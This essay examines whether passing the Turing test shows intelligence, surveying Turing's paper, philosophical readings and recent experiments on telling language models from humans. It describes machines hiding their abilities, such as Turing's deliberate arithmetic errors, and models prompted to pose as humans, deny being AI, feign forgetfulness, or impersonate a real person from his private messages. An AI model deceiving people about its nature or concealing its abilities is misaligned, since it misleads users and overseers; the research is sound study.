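# Does Behaving Like a Human Show Intelligence? The Case for Scepticism about Indistinguishability Tests

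## What did Turing propose, and what is the test supposed to show?

The Turing test is a text conversation in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a human being. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (*Mind*, 1950) as a replacement for the question whether machines can think. According to the science writer Philip Ball in *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?*, the popular view is that a machine that passes has crossed some significant threshold. Ball also reports that almost all the speakers at a Royal Society meeting for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper agreed that the test means very little and never meant more.

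A machine and a human are indistinguishable when an interrogator does no better than chance at telling them apart. That result holds only for a particular interrogator under particular conditions, and people draw very different conclusions from it. Some of the disagreement is real, but some arises because people are defending and attacking different claims under the same name.

### The game of 1950

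Turing's paper begins with a parlour game played by three people. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit out of sight of an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and must decide which is which. A tries to mislead C, so if C asks about the length of X's hair, A may claim to have strands nine inches long. B tries to help C, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to answer truthfully. She can add that she is the woman and that C should ignore the man, but A can type the same thing. The players answer by teleprinter so that C cannot identify them by their voices.

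Then a machine takes A's part. Turing asked whether C would decide wrongly as often as when a man and a woman were playing, and he replaced the question "Can machines think?" with this one.

Read literally, Turing's description requires the machine to pass as a woman, and a few scholars interpret it that way. But later in the paper he gives B's part to a man, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* sides with those who think he meant the machine to pass simply as a human being. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his 2004 introduction to Turing's paper, argues that on this view the game between the man and the woman still sets the standard, because the machine has to fool C as often as the human impostor does.

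In the now standard form of the test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, one human and one machine. The human tries to help the interrogator. The machine may use any trick that could make the interrogator misidentify it, including answering "No" to "Are you a computer?"

The interrogator may ask about almost any subject. Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the witness declines, saying it cannot write poetry), a chess position with a mate in one, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about thirty seconds the witness answers 105,621 instead of the correct 105,721. Turing does not comment on the error there, but he later says that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine. A machine can therefore do better in the game, at least in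 arithmetic, by hiding its ability.

### Why Turing dropped the question

Turing declined to settle whether machines can think by defining "machine" and "think". If the definitions follow ordinary usage, he wrote, the answer becomes a matter for something like a Gallup poll, which is absurd. Further on he calls the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport suggests another motive in *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026). Around 1950 "machines can think" was close to a contradiction in terms, and a Merriam-Webster dictionary of 1958 still gave a sense of "machine" that made machines unintelligent by definition. Anyone who relied on ordinary usage would have ruled out thinking machines before engineers had built a plausible candidate.

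The game avoids the need to define "machine" and "think". It also separates a person's physical capacities from their intellectual ones. Artificial skin would give nobody a higher opinion of a machine's mind, and because the answers are typed, it can't affect the result. Blay Whitby, in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* (1997), sees the influence of Turing's codebreaking here. Wartime cryptanalysts had to deduce the physical build of the German Enigma machine from patterns in its output, and the interrogator must likewise work out what is in the other room from its output alone.

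Turing claimed only that the new question was "closely related" to the old one, and he granted that opinions would differ about replacing one with the other. Sceptics mostly object to this step. Someone can accept that a machine plays the game very well and still ask what that has to do with thinking.

### The criterion and the forecast

The paper also contains a prediction that people often mistake for the test. Turing believed that in about fifty years programmers would get computers with about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits of storage (some 125 megabytes) to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He was estimating how far engineers would get by the end of the century, not setting how well a machine must play before anyone should call it a thinker.

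Turing's paper is vague about what counts as passing. It does not fix the length of the game or the number of games, as Diane Proudfoot notes in *The Turing Test* (2024), and scholars score the game in different ways, so a machine can pass by one rule and fail by another. Suppose interrogators mistake the man for the woman in 40 games out of 100, and a machine for the human in 32 out of 100. The machine meets Turing's forecast, because interrogators are right in only 68 games. It fails the comparison with which Turing introduced the game, because it fools interrogators less often than the man did. It also fails the rule that interrogators must be wrong in 50 games, as they would be if they were guessing.

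Turing's forecast did not come true on time. James Moor, in *The status and future of the Turing test* (2001), took the results of the 2000 Loebner contest, a yearly competition for conversational programs, to refute it. Copeland has replied that "about fifty years" need not mean exactly fifty, though Turing also speaks of "the end of the century" in the same passage. In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing put success in an unrestricted test at least a hundred years off. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his expectations, and that the only satisfactory support would come from waiting and doing the experiment. A bad guess about when a machine would pass would not count against the test itself.

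Turing also predicted that by the end of the century the use of words and "general educated opinion" would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Rapaport thinks this has come half true. The use of words has shifted, largely because the public now talks to large language models every day, but educated opinion has not settled. A large language model is a neural network, a program that acquires its abilities through training rather than from hand-written rules. It learns from a great deal of text to predict what text comes next, and it produces whole replies by making one such prediction after another. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on models of this kind.

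Turing anticipated something like this when he wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". A test of what a machine does becomes even more tempting when its builders cannot tell from its construction whether it thinks.

### Four claims under one name

On the strongest reading of Turing's test, a machine that passes is intelligent by definition. Robert French, in *The Turing Test* (2000), credits Turing with "an elegant operational definition of thinking". An operational definition identifies a thing with the procedure for measuring it, as if "temperature" meant whatever the thermometer reads. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), points out the problem that such a definition makes the instrument infallible. It becomes absurd to ask whether a machine that passed is really intelligent, or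 whether one that failed did so for some irrelevant reason.

Turing's text does not support reading the game as a definition of thinking. He calls it a criterion, and he allows that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what people do. Such a machine would lose the game. Whitby blames the confusion partly on commentators who renamed the "imitation game" a "test", and says that Turing always kept to "the game", though Turing writes "our test" more than once. In any case, the definition fails because a machine whose principles forbade it to lie would lose when first asked directly whether it was human, however clever it was. An intelligent alien with a very different way of life might lose too. Arguments about intelligent things that cannot or will not imitate people count against this definition, but not against weaker claims about the test.

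Turing probably held that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence but not necessary. Copeland compares this to breathing, since anyone who breathes spontaneously is alive, but a person may be alive without breathing spontaneously. The strength of the claim depends on what "sufficient" means. If it means that nothing without intelligence could conceivably pass, then a single imaginary counterexample refutes it. Block's lookup machine, which converses by finding its replies in a stored list of all sensible conversations, is meant to be one. If it means only that nothing in the actual world will pass without intelligence, which Copeland thinks is all Turing needed, then a machine that could not actually exist is not a counterexample.

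A more modest defender says that passing is evidence of intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Turing's talk of percentages points to this view, and says the strength of the evidence would depend on how long the questioning lasts, how skilled the interrogators and human witnesses are, and how many separate games they play. Moor likewise defends the test as inductive. Better evidence could override a pass, such as the discovery that a hidden person was operating the machine by remote control. The possibility of a fantastical lookup table does little to weaken this view, because what matters is how likely an unintelligent machine is to pass in practice. The relevant objections are that interrogators may see minds too readily and that different inner workings or purposes can lie behind the same replies. Turing's point that we judge other people on similar evidence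 supports the view.

The fourth claim is that passing the test is a good goal for research, which concerns the use of money and effort more than the nature of minds. Whitby objects that aeroplanes came from an understanding of aerodynamics, and that a test demanding a convincing imitation of a bird would have misled engineers and would probably still be beyond us. He adds that an all-or-nothing test doesn't show what partial success would look like. It is not clear that Turing meant the game as a research programme, though the end of his paper does ask what steps researchers should take now if the experiment is to succeed, and suggests building a machine like a child's mind and educating it. Comparisons with other ways of measuring intelligence bear chiefly on this claim. Passing the test can still be good evidence of intelligence even if it is a bad goal for research.

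Distinguishing a guarantee of intelligence from evidence for it resolves at least one puzzle. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2008), Stuart Shieber tries to reconcile two attitudes he considers equally well founded. Most philosophers agree that the test fails as a sufficient condition for intelligence, yet if a machine passed a full version, refusing to call it intelligent would seem merely stubborn. These attitudes need not conflict, because the philosophers deny that passing guarantees intelligence in every conceivable case, while the reluctance to refuse is a response to evidence. The speakers Ball reports go further. They complain that people project minds onto mindless things, which casts doubt on the evidence as well.

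### One conversation and a disposition to converse

Scholars also disagree about why Turing thought he could replace one question with the other, and Proudfoot sorts their answers into three readings. On the behaviourist reading, thinking is just behaving as if you think. On the inductive reading, success in the game is evidence that the machine imitates the relevant features of a thinking person's brain. On the response-dependent reading, a machine thinks if people in the game react to it as a thinking thing. Proudfoot holds the response-dependent reading, and in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022) she takes it to give a sufficient condition for thinking, but not a necessary one.

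Block explains in another essay that behaviourists define the mental by dispositions, or tendencies to behave in certain ways given certain stimuli, rather than by what somebody happens to have done. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile because of what would happen if it fell. Similarly, a disposition to converse sensibly covers all the questions that nobody asked. One game contains only a handful of questions, and a witness who has the disposition may fail because the connection drops, while one who lacks it may pass by luck. In his 1981 paper, Block uses this distinction to avoid a definition that would make the test infallible. If intelligence is a disposition, a single test result can be wrong about it.

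A system's performance is what it does on a given occasion, and its competence is the underlying ability that people take the performance to show. Inferring competence from performance takes two steps. The first is to infer from the games played how the machine would do in games not played, and repetition makes this inference safer. A machine that fools interrogators by luck in three games out of ten will fool them five times in a row only about once in 400 attempts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that enough long games against varied experts can make the chance of a fluke as small as anyone wishes.

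Repeating the game gives less support to the other step, from reliably good answers to the ability behind them. Turing remarked that the game without the human witness is already used as the oral examination, to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". Examiners trust it because they know that no student can memorise a reply to every follow-up question. Whether the same inference works for a machine depends on how the machine produces its answers, and a sceptic will say that no number of extra games can settle that.

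## Do people still tell machines from humans in controlled tests?

For decades no machine convincingly passed, so nobody needed to decide what a pass would prove. Programmers kept entering contests such as Loebner's, but these declined from the late 2010s, according to *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*. At tests held at the Royal Society in June 2014, each judge knew that one hidden partner was a human and the other a machine. *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* reprints some of the transcripts so that readers can guess which partners were human. In one, the hidden partner complains about the judge's grammar and asks for capitals and punctuation, and the judge apologises.

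Large language models have made machines harder to tell from humans. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, describe an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. Players identified their partner correctly in 68% of games overall, but in only 60% of games against a bot. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, point out that the interrogator in a two-party game like this one can compare the machine only with a mental picture of a human being. The interrogator also does not know how many of the partners are machines, so someone inclined to call everybody human will be fooled by every machine. In earlier three-party tests with older language models, interrogators spotted the machine more than 90% of the time.

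### The three-party experiment

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists then at the University of California San Diego, released their three-party study as a preprint in March 2025, and the journal *PNAS* published it in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at their university and 158 others through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. In each round, the interrogator used a split screen to exchange typed messages with a fellow participant and a machine at the same time, for up to five minutes. The interrogator then said which was the human, how confident they were, and why. After exclusions, 1,023 rounds remained, with a median of eight messages in 4.2 minutes.

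The main machine witnesses were GPT-4.5, from OpenAI, and LLaMa-3.1-405B, from Meta. Each played with two prompts. In the minimal prompt, Jones and Bergen told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it the rules, a description of the interface and some recent news. The persona prompt added an instruction to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had chosen this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played with the minimal prompt only.

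The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human, and guessing would give 50%.

| Machine witness | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona prompt | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
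| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

When GPT-4.5 was given the persona prompt, interrogators picked it as the human in 73% of games. If they could not tell it from the human participants, they would have picked it half the time. They were therefore responding to some real difference, but mistaking it for a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human. Jones and Bergen concede that this might count as failing a test of indistinguishability. They reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so if two real people competed as witnesses, one might well win most of the games.

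The 56% for LLaMa with the persona combines 65% on Prolific with 45% among the undergraduates, so it is less secure than it looks. Jones and Bergen count the 45% as a pass because it is not significantly below chance, meaning that luck could easily explain the shortfall. But LLaMa played only 108 games against undergraduates, so the result is also compatible with undergraduates being right as often as 64% of the time.

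A win rate near 50% can mean that the machine is a good imitation, or that bored interrogators are clicking at random. The experiment included ELIZA to help tell these apart. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum created in the 1960s, imitates a psychiatrist using hand-written rules and is much less capable than a language model. Random clicking would have given it a win rate of about 50% too. It won 23% of its games, so the interrogators were paying attention. This check is coarse, though, since people who can spot ELIZA may still miss subtler differences.

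More of the machines succeed by the 70% figure in Turing's forecast than by the 50% rule. Interrogators were right in 64% of games against GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt and in 62% against LLaMa, so both models met the forecast without any persona. On Prolific, ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, came within three points of it. The 70% figure is therefore a poor standard for thinking, which is another reason to read it as a forecast.

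### Fifteen minutes

The published version of the study adds a replication with games of fifteen minutes instead of five. Jones and Bergen recruited 205 more people on Prolific, who played 396 games and exchanged a median of 22 messages with each witness. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of its games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. GPT-5's figure is only marginally above chance, but interrogators could not reliably tell either GPT-5 or LLaMa from the human.

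The fall from 73% to 59% does not show that extra time helps interrogators, because the model also changed. LLaMa allows a fairer comparison, since it used the same persona with Prolific participants in both studies. Its win rate fell from 65% to 56%, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in nine. In the five-minute games, interrogators facing LLaMa also did better when the game ran longer. But in the fifteen-minute games, the number of messages made no difference to accuracy. Jones and Bergen suggest trying games of an hour or more, expert interrogators, rewards for correct answers, and practice with feedback.

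### What the interrogators went by

Turing's sample questions were about poetry, arithmetic and chess, but Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk. In 61% of games they asked about the witness's day, job or other personal details, and in 50% they asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences. In 19% they asked outright whether the witness was human. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. A game could fall into more than one category.

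The most popular approaches were not the most successful. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because models train on a great deal of text about experiences such as falling in love or feeling the wind. Interrogators were most often right when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", an instruction meant to make a model ignore its other instructions. Few people tried either, and Jones and Bergen cannot say whether these methods improved accuracy or whether skilful interrogators happened to use them.

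When interrogators explained their verdicts, they mentioned linguistic style most often (27%), then the flow of the conversation (23%). Many said they could just tell. One of the more reliable reasons for judging a witness human was that the witness did not know something, whereas in an exam ignorance counts against the candidate. Turing expected a machine to hide its skill at arithmetic, but a language model has to hide a much wider range of knowledge.

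The undergraduates were better interrogators than the Prolific participants. They asked more logic and mathematics questions, but they also did better with nearly every other strategy, so their choice of questions does not explain the gap. Jones and Bergen think shared background may explain it, since a student can ask another student about campus lunch spots or current slang. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use helped in either group.

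### Humanlikeness and intelligence

Jones and Bergen cautiously conclude that, on one interpretation, the test measures humanlikeness and does not directly test intelligence. In 1950 a machine's lack of intelligence was the obvious thing that would give it away, so testing for humanlikeness was much the same as testing for intelligence. Now that machines are good at mathematics and chess, interrogators look for something else. Bergen is firmer in *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's account of the study, where he says that the test is increasingly measuring humanlikeness.

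The strongest evidence against treating win rate as a measure of intelligence is the effect of the persona prompt. GPT-4.5's win rate doubled when it was told to act like a shy young person who uses slang, although the model and its knowledge were the same. Similarly, ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, a far more capable system, and some interrogators judged it human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect from an AI.

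Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but are less able to work out for themselves what that would take. If so, failing under the minimal prompt does expose a missing intellectual ability, though it is disputed whether the credit for a pass with the persona prompt then belongs to the model or to the people who wrote the prompt. Jones and Bergen also deny that simple tricks can explain the passes. Each game is a direct comparison with a real person, so to pass, a machine must seem more human than the person in half its games. That answers the worry that interrogators are gullible, but it does not show that they judge by anything deep. If they decide mainly by style, a machine can win by having the more convincing style.

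Jones and Bergen still treat the test as one kind of evidence among others, with the advantage over a fixed list of questions that an interrogator can follow up a weak answer.

### When the judge only reads

In a broader study, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI models on six tasks, then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* on 26 October 2026, after earlier versions titled *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* The researchers call their tests "Turing-like" because in most of them the judge asks no questions. The judge sees one answer, or one finished conversation, and says whether a human or a machine produced it.

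In the three language tasks, people and machines wrote a caption for a picture, gave the first word that a cue word brought to mind, or held a conversation. In the other three, they named the dominant colour of a picture, listed three things visible in it, or produced a sequence of eye movements across it.

| Task | Human answers judged human | Machine answers judged human |
|---|---|---|
| Picture captions | 67% | 54% |
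| Word associations | 58% | 53% |
| Conversation | 66% | 53% |
| Dominant colour | 55% | 39% |
| Objects in a picture | 53% | 37% |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% |

If machines and people were indistinguishable, the two figures in each row would match. Judges called more than half of the machine-written captions human, which sounds like a pass, but they called two thirds of the human-written ones human. Zhang and colleagues combine the two kinds of success in a single score, which they call imitation detectability:

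detectability = ½ × (share of human answers judged human + share of machine answers judged machine)

A score of 0.5 means judges do no better than guessing, and 1.0 means they are always right. The score for conversation was ½ × (0.66 + 0.47), or about 0.57. It was also 0.57 for captions, and it was 0.53 for word associations, so on average judges still did slightly better than guessing.

These averages mix old and new models. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, do all six tasks without special training, its detectability was between 0.44 and 0.56. A score of 0.5 is chance, so judges were guessing or close to it on every task.

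The eye-movement result deserves less weight than the rest. As a check, the researchers laid the same eye movements over different pictures, and judges did no better than guessing. Judges did notice absurd patterns, such as an eye that stays on one random spot, 82% of the time. A machine can pass this test because most people don't know what a normal scan of a picture looks like.

Zhang and colleagues also used simple computer programs as judges. Most were classifiers trained on labelled examples to separate human answers from machine ones, using numerical summaries of the words, pictures or eye movements. The programs beat the human judges at every task except colour. On eye movements, they recognised 79% of the human answers and 80% of the machine ones. So the machines' answers differ from people's in regular ways that most people miss. People judged conversations between the chatbot BlenderBot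 and another AI to be human 67% of the time, slightly more often than conversations between two real people (64%), but the classifier detected BlenderBot more easily than any other model.

The comparison favours the classifiers, because they trained on far more examples than people saw. When the classifiers trained on only as many examples as the human judges had in a separate training exercise, they did worse than people on captions and about as well on conversation. They also did slightly worse than people on conversations with models not included in their training. Language models with no special training can be poor judges. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports a test in which seven chatbots acting as judges identified only three AI participants in 98 tests.

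Zhang and colleagues recruited 33 AI experts, who recognised machine answers more accurately than other judges did but were no better at recognising human ones. In contrast, Jones and Bergen found that knowing about language models made no difference. The results may conflict partly because Jones and Bergen relied on ordinary participants' own reports of how much they knew and did not recruit experts.

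People also do somewhat better than chance when judging who wrote longer arguments. *A moral Turing test*, listed among Google DeepMind's publications, reports experiments in which participants read justifications for moral and other choices and judged whether a person or a language model had written them. Their accuracy was consistently above chance but below 75%. Length, typing errors and the use of the first person influenced their guesses. They were less likely to agree with a justification if they believed an AI had written it, whether or not one had.

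Zhang and colleagues state that they are not trying to measure intelligence. Their data support this caution, because the caption-writing models that scored highest on the usual accuracy measures were not the best imitators. A machine that mistakes a half-hidden dog for a wolf imitates people well if people make the same mistake.

### When the judge can ask questions

Zhang and colleagues also ran a live version on a mobile app. In each test, a judge questioned a hidden human and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, for 1, 5, 10 or 20 exchanges. The judges correctly told the human from the machine every time, even in a variation in which the human tried to pass for a machine.

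Antipov (2026) reports in *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей*, a Russian news article on the study, that there were ten live conversations. Someone guessing would get all ten right only about once in a thousand attempts, so the judges could almost certainly tell machines from humans. But judges who are right 80% of the time would get all ten right about once in ten attempts, so the perfect score does not show that the judges never make mistakes.

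The judges had several clues that have little to do with intelligence. GPT-3.5 sometimes refused a question and said it was an AI. Its replies differed from people's in length and timing, even though the researchers had added delays and word limits. Judges could also ask about family and feelings, and GPT-3.5 answered these questions badly despite having an invented personal profile. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with another Meta model, Llama 3 70B, and switched off its safeguards. With 28 people and 188 trials, judges no longer had a perfect record, although they still did better as the number of exchanges rose.

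Being able to ask questions helped judges detect a model trained to refuse and to identify itself, but helped much less when those habits were gone. Similarly, Jones and Bergen found that the same models did far better with instructions on how to behave. In both studies, much of the behaviour that gave models away in quick interrogations was something their makers or users can change.

### Imitating one particular person

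Passing as an unspecified human is easier than passing as someone the interrogator knows. In November 2026 Wellyanto and colleagues proposed a harder game, in which an interrogator chats with a friend and an impersonator and must identify the friend. Ten groups of three people who knew one another first played it among themselves. The researchers then built a system around a language model that could search ten years of one researcher's private messages, and 20 of that researcher's friends and colleagues acted as interrogators.

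In ten rounds the system competed against a human friend who was also pretending to be the researcher, and interrogators chose the system in seven. In twenty rounds it competed against the actual researcher, and interrogators correctly chose the researcher in thirteen. Neither figure differs reliably from chance, and Wellyanto and colleagues treat both as only suggestive. Thirteen out of twenty is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%, so friends may be guessing or may be quite good at telling the system from the researcher. Interrogators would have needed fifteen correct answers to do significantly better than guessing on the usual statistical test.

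The rules also help the impersonator. Each round has a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, because a question like "What did I give you for your last birthday?" would expose the impersonator at once. Friends therefore had to rely on vocabulary, personality and whatever facts came up, without the shared memories they would normally use to check who they were talking to.

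## What follows when an interrogator cannot tell the difference?

A machine passes the Turing test when interrogators fail to find a difference between it and a person. How much a pass shows depends on how well they searched. The AI researchers Hayes and Ford make this one of their main arguments against the test in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995).

### Designing an experiment to detect nothing

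Hayes and Ford write that graduate students in psychology learn early never to design an experiment to detect nothing. Psychologists call this mistake "confirming the null hypothesis", where the null hypothesis is the assumption that there is no difference to find. An experiment can give good grounds for rejecting that assumption if it finds a difference too large to put down to luck, but a failure to find one is much harder to interpret. Nobody can say in advance how hard to look for something that may not be there, and a critic can always ask afterwards, "what if one had looked harder, or differently?"

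If a machine reliably passes, Hayes and Ford say that either its intelligence is genuine or the interrogator was not clever enough to ask questions that would expose an imitation. To decide between these, we would have to know which questions would do that, and so what separates a thinking thing from a good imitation of one, which is the question Turing introduced the game to avoid.

A negative result can be informative if we know what the test can detect. A doctor who finds no tumour on a good scan has learned something, because she knows roughly how small a tumour the scan can show. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how small a difference between a human and a machine an interrogator can detect in five minutes of small talk.

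Hayes and Ford also argue that the game has no stable endpoint. In Turing's original version, a man pretends to be a woman. A good interrogator would know the linguist Robin Lakoff's finding that American women tend to use more colour words than men, distinguishing crimson from scarlet where a man would say red. A good impostor must therefore know it too, and be ready to debate puce and magenta. Researchers may find more such differences, and each discovery would raise the standard. The impostor also has to think constantly about the impression he is making. Hayes and Ford conclude that a machine built to win would be an "artificial con artist".

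Their remaining complaint about the design is that it cannot measure partial success. If one in ten of the man's remarks gave him away, he would lose nearly every game, even if the other nine were perfect. Modern experiments do produce a graded score, the win rate, but it depends heavily on the length of the game. If a witness has a 10% chance of giving itself away in each reply, it will get through five replies without a slip about 59% of the time, but through twenty only about 12% of the time.

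Some sceptics go too far when they argue that half the human population would fail the test because the interrogator must call one of the two witnesses a machine. A person who loses half their games to an equally convincing rival has not failed in any lasting sense. But whenever a machine wins, the interrogator has taken a person for a machine, so people often lack whatever the game measures.

### Thirty-six games in Finnish

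An experiment published in September 2026 shows how little passing the test can establish. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish. They expected it to fail because models probably train on far less Finnish than English, and because everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language.

Thirty-six people recruited through Tampere University completed the experiment. Each interrogated two witnesses, ChatGPT and another participant, while serving as the human witness for someone else. After every question, interrogators saw both answers, chose the one they thought was human, and said how confident they were and why. They had to do this at least three times before giving a final verdict. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes.

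Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to ChatGPT and asked it to write a suitable prompt for its own persona. The prompt told the witness to be a Finn aged 18 to 35 who wanted to seem ordinary rather than intelligent or helpful, and who might forget details or dodge a question. This is a strong example of what Hayes and Ford say the game rewards. The researchers added one instruction, that each answer should be about as long as the human's.

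In the final verdicts, 17 interrogators were right, 16 were wrong, and 3 were so unsure that Segersven and Henttonen counted them as undecided. The model passed because the interrogators' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, the criterion the researchers had stated beforehand.

Leaving out the undecided games, interrogators were right in 17 of 33, or 52%. The 95% interval, the range of true accuracies reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 34% to 69%. The result is therefore compatible with guessing, with picking the human two times out of three, which would mean interrogators could often tell the two apart, and with mistaking the machine for the human most of the time.

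The interrogators would have needed 23 right answers out of 33 to do significantly better than guessing. Interrogators whose true accuracy was 65% would get that many only about one time in three. In the other two thirds of such experiments, the machine would pass even though people can usually spot it.

The pass rule therefore favours small experiments. In a test of five games a machine could not fail at all. Luck alone makes all five verdicts right, or all five wrong, about once in 16 attempts, and researchers usually call a result significant only if luck would produce it less than once in 20. To avoid this problem, statisticians work out a study's power, which is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. The number of games this takes rises steeply as the difference shrinks:

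| True accuracy of interrogators | Games needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 75% | about 30 |
| 70% | about 47 |
| 65% | about 85 |
| 60% | about 195 |
| 55% | nearly 800 |

The Finnish experiment was large enough to detect interrogators who are right three times in four, but not interrogators who are much less accurate. Jones and Bergen's study was far bigger, but it had at most 254 games for any one machine, so it could not have reliably detected an accuracy of 55% either.

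A fairer rule would fix a margin in advance and require evidence that accuracy lies below it. In Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games, interrogators facing LLaMa with a persona prompt were right in 67 of 151 games. The 95% interval is about 36% to 53%, so it is unlikely that those interrogators had any worthwhile ability to find the human. The usual rule counts both this and the Finnish result as passes, even though the Finnish result rules out only an accuracy above 69%.

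### Reading the signs backwards

Segersven and Henttonen point out that their score cannot separate skilful mimicry from poor judging, so they looked at the interrogators' reasons. They coded 178 judgements, one for each question an interrogator asked. Sixteen interrogators cited colloquial Finnish in 23 judgements, always as a sign of a human. Two of these judgements were right, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. In one game, the interrogator asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One witness recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The other said not to worry so much about what people think, using a colloquial verb form and leaving out a comma. The interrogator took the second witness, which was ChatGPT, for the human because of this style.

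These interrogators had noticed a real difference. Someone who did the opposite and took the more colloquial witness for the machine would have been right in 15 of the 17 decided cases. The numbers are small and Segersven and Henttonen found the pattern only afterwards, but luck would rarely produce such a lopsided result. One likely reason for the difference is that ChatGPT had been prompted to use everyday expressions and avoid writing too formally, while the humans had only minimal instructions.

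Interrogators did better when they judged by what they knew of language models' abilities and habits, or by whether the witness seemed to have a personal life. Errors about style brought the average down to near 50%. So an overall result at chance can hide that some interrogators were using good evidence and others were misreading it.

### A weak machine and a high win rate

Jones and Bergen admit that a pass requires confirming a null result, and they offer two answers. One is that they included ELIZA, which interrogators usually identified as a machine. This checks that the test can detect a machine, much as a laboratory checks its kit on a sample known to be infected.

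This check shows only that interrogators can detect a difference as large as the one between ELIZA and a person. They may still miss smaller ones. Testing several machines, each a little more convincing than the last, would better indicate the smallest difference they can detect. The Finnish experiment did not include even one weak machine.

They also answer that GPT-4.5 with a persona did better than 50%. Careless or random judging pulls a win rate towards 50%, so it can't explain 73% over 254 games. Hayes and Ford's objection to null results doesn't apply, because this is a positive finding. But these interrogators were misreading a real difference, much like the Finns who trusted colloquial language, and a better interrogator might use the same difference to judge correctly most of the time. To find out, researchers have to examine the text separately from the people who judge it.

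### Is the difference in the text?

In *Beyond pass or fail* (October 2026), Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues distinguish two reasons why an interrogator might be unable to tell the difference. In a failure of encoding, the machine's answers resemble people's so closely that the text carries no information about who wrote it, so no interrogator, however skilled, could beat chance. In a failure of readout, the text contains that information but the interrogator does not extract it. Only a failure of encoding would show that the machine's answers are equivalent to a person's.

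Zhao and colleagues used answers to the Strange Stories test, which psychologists use to study how people understand other minds. Each short story involves something like irony, deception or a misunderstanding, and the reader must explain what a character thinks or does. The researchers kept only answers that earned full marks, so that nobody could identify the machine by its mistakes. They paired 119 answers from GPT-4 and 120 from the newer GPT-5 with human answers to the same stories. 3,824 people each read one story with one pair of answers. Some had to pick out the human's answer and others the machine's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also each judged the pairs that contained their own answers.

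A plain percentage of right answers can mix up skill with habit, because some judges tend to choose whichever answer comes first. Zhao and colleagues therefore report sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is how often a judge says "first" when the answer they are looking for comes first, and the false-alarm rate is how often they say "first" when it comes second. The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A judge with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a d′ of 2 and is right 84% of the time. A judge who says "first" 84% of the time regardless of the order has a d′ of 0 and is right half the time. A negative d′ means the judge can tell the answers apart but labels them the wrong way round.

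| Judge | Machine answers by | Task | d′ | Right, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | Find the machine's | 1.36 | 75% |
| People | GPT-4 | Find the human's | 1.10 | 71% |
| People | GPT-5 | Find the machine's | 0.77 | 65% |
| People | GPT-5 | Find the human's | 0.27 | 55% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Find the machine's | 0.79 | 62% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Find the human's | −1.11 | 30% |
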